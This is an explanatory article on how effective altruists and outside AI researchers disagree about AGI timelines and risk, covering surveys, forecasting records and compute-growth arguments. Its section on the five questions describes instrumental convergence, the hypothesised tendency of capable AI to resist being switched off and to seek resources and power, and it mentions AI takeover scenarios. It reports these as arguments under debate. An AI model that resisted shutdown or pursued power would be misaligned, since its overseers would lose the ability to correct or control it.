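# The disagreement between AI researchers and effective altruists about artificial general intelligence

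## Who disagrees, and about which questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, and learn to do, the range of intellectual work that people can. Many people in the effective altruism movement (EA) expect such a system within years and think it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers outside the movement think some part of this argument is wrong, though they disagree about which part. The two groups have argued for more than a decade, mostly in blog posts, forum threads and podcasts.

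### How effective altruism came to AI risk

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. According to *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's standard introduction, scholars at Oxford University formalized the idea. Much of the early work concerned poverty. Some charities help a hundred times as many people as others for the same money, so the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. The movement has no central authority or membership, according to *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on its main website. People in it work mostly on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and choose among problems by how large, neglected and solvable each one is.

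That way of choosing causes explains much of why effective altruists turned to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who counts the people who might live in the future will place a high value on even a small cut in such a risk, and in 2010 hardly anybody was working on the risk from AI. The best-known academic account of the worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a hostile talk published on Idle Words, summarizes the book as arguing that a runaway growth of machine intelligence is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to start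 the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten.

Funding and institutions grew alongside the books. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), paid for research on AI safety and published long reports of its own. Bostrom and Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in 2024. In California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been making a more pessimistic version of the case since before EA had a name. A newer group, Forethought, works on other possible problems. Its main agenda, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), considers a century of technological progress in a decade and lists challenges including AI takeover, concentrated power and the governance of space.

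Some effective altruists did not welcome AI risk as a new cause. Wise (2022), in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, describes meeting the idea in 2011 and disliking it. Wise was already committed to global health and did not want the competition, and giving money to MIRI seemed to be the only concrete thing to do about AI. Like many others, Wise later moved toward the cause. In the movement's first survey, in 2015, global health was clearly the top cause. AI risk had caught up by 2024, when 35% of respondents called it a top priority and 30% said the same of global health, according to Pedersen and Moss in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. The movement's priorities still extend well beyond AI. Respondents who were asked to divide its resources gave about 37% to present-day human causes, 35% to long-term ones and 24% to animals.

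### Rationalists, safety researchers and labels

Rationalists are easy to confuse with effective altruists. According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, their community grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky created in 2009, and around his earlier essays on reasoning. A contributor to the forum thread *Why should EA care about rationality (and vice-versa)?* writes that rationalists ask how to think clearly, while effective altruists ask how to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists learned about AI risk through LessWrong. But Wise (2025) argues in *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* that most people who identify with one group do not identify with the other, citing LessWrong's 2024 survey, in which only a quarter of respondents identified as effective altruists.

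AI safety has become a profession that people can enter without holding any view about charity. MacAskill, a founder of EA, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the field now has its own institutions and that AI safety groups often displace EA groups on university campuses. He also estimates that a newcomer doing technical safety research can earn about a million dollars a year at some employers, including shares.

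People disagree about who counts as an effective altruist. MacAskill quotes a colleague's list of influential people who are "at the very least EA-adjacent", which includes Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky (2025) writes as a hostile outsider in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accusing EA's main funder and its Oxford thinkers of having expected AGI far too late and greatly underestimated the danger. "Rationalist" is a better label for Yudkowsky, and for Scott Alexander, who writes the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten and has publicly defended EA. Both argue that superhuman AI is coming and dangerous, and effective altruists rely heavily on their work, but neither speaks for the movement. "Effective altruist" fits people such as MacAskill, Ord and Wise, who identify with EA. An "outside critic" is a researcher or philosopher outside EA who disputes its usual view of AGI.

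The labels "AI researcher" and "effective altruist" predict opinion only loosely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, are not effective altruists, but both signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction to its case, quotes Hinton as calling a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was really above 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, rejects the extinction argument.

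Opinion inside EA is just as scattered. In reply to Yudkowsky, Ord cited a 2017 exercise in which staff of the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, also carries direct attacks on the usual view. One is a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, works on automating labour. They complain that the AI safety community has "no single text" to answer, so they responded to Yudkowsky and a co-author instead. This is a real difficulty for critics, because a good reply to Yudkowsky may not address what a more moderate effective altruist believes.

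*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a separate disagreement about AI, between researchers who study present harms such as bias and those who fear uncontrollable future systems. Its main warning also applies here: the two stereotypes overlap, members of each camp disagree with one another, and many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise found a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

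### What the systems are

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers then use examples and human ratings to train the network to follow instructions.

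In reinforcement learning, which follows the first stage of training, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so a model can get better at solving these problems without human solutions to copy. An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. It chooses an action, such as running code or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or stops. Critics who describe these systems as text predictors are thinking of the first stage of training, while people who fear that AI will pursue goals of its own are mostly thinking of reinforcement learning and agents.

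### The five questions

The dispute breaks into five questions.

1. Can present methods reach AGI? Developers have improved models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power and data while keeping the basic method much the same. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that each generation has been more intelligent than the last, that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human level, and that some later model will therefore pass it. This is an argument about where the road leads, and it contains no date. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, flatly denies that OpenAI and Anthropic are able to create superintelligence. Other critics point to a missing part. It may be continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience while in use, without a separate training run. Or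 it may be a world model, an internal model with which a system predicts what its actions will do to its surroundings.

2. How fast does ability turn into real-world effect? Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by people and organisations, and it can lag far behind invention. The distinction matters for reading any timeline, the usual word for a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020, had a median of about 2050. As Barnett pointed out in the same exchange with Yudkowsky, however, Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", software able to raise the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Barnett's own median for that is around 2045. Somebody could agree with Barnett and still expect AGI by 2030.

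3. Can AI research run away? An intelligence explosion is runaway progress in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster. It takes more than AI that helps programmers. The gains from one round have to outpace the growing difficulty of the next, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could break the loop.

4. Would capable systems seek power? Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The classic reason to fear failure is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and to gain resources and power. A machine built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess would both do worse if somebody switched them off. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial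 superintelligence (ASI), thinks the focus on rogue machines has misled people. For Nielsen the deeper danger is the sheer power that such a technology confers, along with easier routes to other dangerous technologies. A critic who shows that rogue AI is implausible has not yet answered that.

5. How should people reason and act when they are this uncertain? Nobody can run a controlled trial on human extinction. Effective altruists therefore tend to weigh the size of a possible harm against its probability, with rough estimates where data are missing, and on that reckoning even a 5% risk of extinction justifies a very large effort. Critics doubt that such numbers mean enough to be worth multiplying, and some suspect the motives and money behind them. There is also the matter of whom to trust: AI researchers, say, or superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts of world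 events. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who ranked AI risk highly were more inclined to reject deferring to mainstream experts on most topics. A poll of AI researchers will probably move these people less than its authors might hope.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute, and people on the same side can have different cruxes. Newport's case depends mainly on whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. For someone who expects AGI in five years but thinks it will be easy to control, the crux is whether AGI would seek power.

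One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to assign a probability to each step leading to it and multiply. Joe Carlsmith did roughly this in a report for Open Philanthropy and arrived at about 5%, a figure that Carlsmith later raised. Yudkowsky calls this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The multiplication is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way. Suppose that catastrophe requires three steps and someone gives each 60%. The product is about 22%. But the other two steps may be much more likely once the first has happened, and if each then has a 90% chance, the product is about 49%. People can also overestimate the risk by telling a vivid story and forgetting that each step could fail.

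### Accepting the direction, doubting the speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarizes what the worried side expects in three claims, which he calls the "superintelligence perspective". The first is that within a few years AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

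A person could accept all three claims and still expect a very good future, because none of them implies that AI will turn against people. The fourth and fifth questions therefore remain open even for that person.

Williams is not fully convinced, and calls this position "responsible AI scepticism". It starts from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But Williams also thinks the evidence for rapid progress is strong. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For certain software tasks at 50% success, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven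 and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, not that AI is developing in a different direction.

This describes a large middle group well but some critics badly. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. But in a passage Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. If he is right, it is unclear what direction "more capable than humans" refers to, and the disagreement is about more than the speed of progress.

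The disagreement about speed also matters. Thirty years would leave time to test alignment methods on weaker systems and for laws and institutions to adapt, while three years would leave very little. Williams grants that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and says that the chance of the faster scenario should therefore weigh heavily on collective decisions, even for people who think it will probably not happen.

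## How many researchers hold which view, and whose forecasts have held up

The typical AI researcher in recent surveys expects human-level AI around the middle of the century or later, and puts the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 5% or 10%. The best-known forecasters on the worried side think AI could overtake the top human experts by the end of 2027. Researchers answered nearly all of these surveys before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

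### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of such surveys. It polls people who publish at the top AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the project's page for its latest results, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven replied. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out, both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would have adopted. The combined answers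 were far apart:

| What machines can do | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates are inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Respondents probably had different things in mind when they answered the two questions. When asked about "every task", they thought about how good AI will get in general. The occupations question came after they had been asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they were already thinking of jobs that are hard to automate.

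A sceptic who quotes 2116 and an effective altruist who quotes 2047 are citing answers to different questions in the same survey. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

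The median date for "every task" also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026 and described them as "sooner than we thought", but those answers are now two years old.

The figure critics cite most often comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, for a panel report published in 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) notes that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that most of those researchers thought current approaches lacked something AGI needs. It is weaker evidence about when they expected AGI, because a respondent could believe that AGI needs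 a new idea and still expect somebody to have it by 2032. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning and agents as current approaches or as additions to them.

The most recent detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked about an AI system on sale that beats 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25%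 chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters gave 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Counting it, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That puts the date in the late 2050s. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them, so it is only approximate.)

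Effective altruists' own timelines are harder to determine. The movement's 2024 survey asked people to rank causes, and the 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute covered only that institute's staff. Comparisons therefore usually set thousands of researchers against a few prominent forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander describes the live range of opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates left to people who expect present methods to fail. The later end of this range is close to the LEAP experts' forecasts.

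### How many researchers fear catastrophe

AI researchers and effective altruists disagree less about the risk from AGI than about when it will arrive. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and 10% on one version of the question. Ord's estimate was 10%, and Carlsmith's first was about 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance. According to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half did in 2024, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander adds that most of these researchers were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that AI firms invented the worry to sell their products.

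Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will eventually exist. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of the question about catastrophic outcomes, and that all four gave similar results. That answers the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the 5%, but Dietterich's refusal points to a separate problem. If researchers who find the whole approach misguided tend to decline, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole, however the questions are worded.

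O'Donovan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 responses were usable. When asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Deliberate malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

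Intelligibberish, a small news site, misread the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in its report *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). A person who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate topic, which accounted for another 4% of answers. The survey does show that existential risk is not foremost in most researchers' minds, which is consistent with a median estimate of 5%. AI researchers and effective altruists disagree less about the probability of extinction than about how to respond to it.

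Some researchers may never have encountered the argument for existential risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree about that risk. Intelligibberish reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. People who are already worried are more likely to read the safety literature, so this correlation doesn't show that knowledge produces concern. Someone can also have good reasons to reject the argument's conclusion without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

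Opinion also varies by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have money and careers tied to rapid progress.

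Researchers have probably become more worried since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce agrees. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

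### What forecasters expected in 2022

The best test of forecasting ability so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would lead the two groups to agree about the risks, but the groups still disagreed, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts.

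Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The other resolved AI benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). Across all four, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

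Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, so neither was simply too cautious about technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple algorithm that extended current trends was more accurate than individual forecasters.

The worried side did not clearly foresee the Olympiad result either. In a public exchange in early 2022, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky's figure was seven times the superforecasters', but still well below 50%.

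Harder mathematics followed the same pattern. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve one, according to VentureBeat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI solved one in September 2026. Williams describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November.

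By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had changed their minds and expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters' near-term forecasts may still have been too low. They expected the longest task AI could complete with that reliability to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

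Forecasters sympathetic to AI risk have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that scaling would keep working, but Alexander no longer considers its central date, in the 2050s, plausible. In January 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours half the time, Cotra predicted that AI would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few long tasks. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra had relied mainly on the average doubling rate since 2019, and recent progress had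 been faster.

### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has the strongest public record on the worried side. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Williams judges to have held up surprisingly well. *AI 2027* (April 2025), which he wrote with Alexander and others, is a more detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

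The year 2027 was closer to a fast case than to the team's prediction, though people often treat it as the prediction. As Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, it was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and the other contributors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events. On the quantities they could measure, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best system had reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had forecast, while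 its valuation was behind their forecast.

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, thought this grade was too generous. The most important factor in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team had given itself only 17% on that measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Newman corrected his article, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had still admitted that the team overestimated how useful the tools were when it wrote the scenario.

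Kokotajlo and Newman also disagreed about what AI companies' revenue showed. Kokotajlo pointed out that it had overtaken the scenario's figures, and took this as a sign of real-world ability. Newman agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was enormous for so young a technology, but thought it small for systems as capable as the benchmark scores suggest. One of Newman's readers made what may be the most useful objection, which is that *AI 2027* predicts steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and accuracy about the first is not much evidence for the second.

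The team's own dates have swung widely:

- In December 2025 its new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.
- By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had come forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because software agents were improving faster than expected, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
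- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

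These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by that month. The team can reasonably say that it is following the evidence, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Since one report changed the forecast this much, the next could reverse the change.

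### The sceptics' predictions, and the early dates that failed

Critics have made fewer predictions with dates, so their record is harder to judge. Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity has no date, and no benchmark result could refute it. LeCun has been more specific. In a 2022 interview he said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, even if it were "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the present kind of language model in three to five years. That forecast remains open until 2030.

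Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022. It has held up poorly as a forecast of capabilities, and Williams considers such confident predictions a mark of irresponsible scepticism. Marcus also offered that year to bet $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but the outcome is not yet known. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he complains that *AI 2027* has vivid flourishes that belong in a thriller. That may be fair criticism of the writing, but it is not a forecast that events can test.

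The worried side has also made failed forecasts, and some are worse. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a small team at the institute that became MIRI to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The earliest median in the Future of Humanity Institute's 2017 exercise was 2024, and that year passed without AGI. A critic can fairly point out that some people on this side have been predicting catastrophe for 25 years. But Yudkowsky based his date on a plan to write a mind by hand, while the recent forecasts extend measured trends in existing systems. His failed forecast is more a reason to distrust his confidence about dates than to distrust the trends.

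### From capabilities to risk

Since about 2020, people who expected rapid progress in AI have mostly forecast more accurately than people who expected it to hit a limit. To test whether accuracy was related to views on catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. This is a weak test, since only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, but it provides no evidence that better forecasters are either more or less worried about catastrophe.

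Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores is probably only weakly connected to accuracy in predicting catastrophe. Predicting a benchmark score mostly means judging whether a trend will continue, while predicting a catastrophe also requires a view about what aims AI systems will have and how well people will defend themselves. For example, the account of the technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has held up well, but Kokotajlo has acknowledged that the scenario's fears about one of its social effects, AI propaganda, were overestimated.

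Given this record, critics who dismissed the danger because they thought AI would never get good at mathematics or programming need another reason, and those who were counting on having decades to prepare should worry more.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence either way. Suppose one person gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1%. If none happens by then, the first person will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only about 1.05. It would favour the second person by a factor of about 20 over someone who had been 95% sure of a catastrophe.

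## The effective altruist case that AGI is near and dangerous

The case has three steps. First, developers have multiplied the resources behind AI year after year, and if they continue for a few more years, they may build a system that can do most intellectual work. Second, that system could do AI research, which would speed up progress further. Third, if some of the systems that follow have aims their makers did not intend, people could permanently lose control of the world. Different writers have developed each step, and a person can accept one without the others.

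### Effective compute

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In his April 2025 article *The Case for AGI by 2030*, he argues that AI progress needs fewer great insights than people imagine, and that much of it is "more like engineering: just do a lot more of the same". Alexander's argument that some later model will pass human level relies on the same pattern of progress.

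The usual measure of "more of the same" is effective compute. It combines training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, with efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third as many calculations, a company that uses as many calculations as before triples its effective compute. Yearly growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

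The first factor is fairly well known. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the same figure (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

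Estimates of the second factor vary enormously. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times by a different route, from the falling price of running open models. But Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of 10 times a year and an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes higher still, using the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. With training compute growing 5 times a year, the results are:

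| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 10× | 10,000× |
| 3× (the common older estimate) | 15× | about 51,000× |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50× | about 6 million× |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 250× | about 4 billion× |

The uncertainty in the last column matters less for forecasting than it appears to. Todd measures progress against the leap from GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4, which in 2023 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. If efficiency has been improving faster than Todd assumed, that leap was also bigger than he assumed. At steady rates, another leap of the same size would take about four years, as the first did, whatever the true rate is. The argument depends much more on whether the growth continues,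 and on whether each multiplication keeps adding about as much ability as the last.

Ho gives a reason to worry about the first of these. Some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older kind of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 on a small training run and about 26 on a run thirty times larger. If much of the efficiency gain works this way, the two factors are not independent, and a slowdown in training compute would also slow efficiency gains.

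### Turning growth into a date

Effective compute has no natural threshold for AGI, so forecasters have to choose one. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy based its thresholds, the "biological anchors", on living things. A brain may do something like 10^15 calculations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so one lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. Repeating all of evolution might take 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on the training needed for a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make each amount affordable. Combining these projections gave her a median of about 2050.

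Developers have since passed the lifetime figure without producing AGI, so that anchor was too low for the methods they used. The evolution figure is so high that it rules out very little. When AI could do almost nothing useful, Cotra's method was a reasonable way to estimate when AGI would arrive, but later forecasters have mostly based their estimates on measurements of what AI systems can do instead of comparisons with the brain.

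Todd's forecast is of this newer kind. He counts four sources of progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, more time to think about each question, and software that turns a model into an agent. He extrapolates the trends in test results, above all METR's time horizon. In April 2025 he expected the time horizon to reach six hours by the end of 2026 on the slower trend, and about a working day on the faster one. METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

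Small gains in reliability can also greatly improve an agent's success on long tasks. Booking a hotel may take 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks (0.9^20), but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. Todd therefore expects agents to go from nearly useless to very useful quite suddenly.

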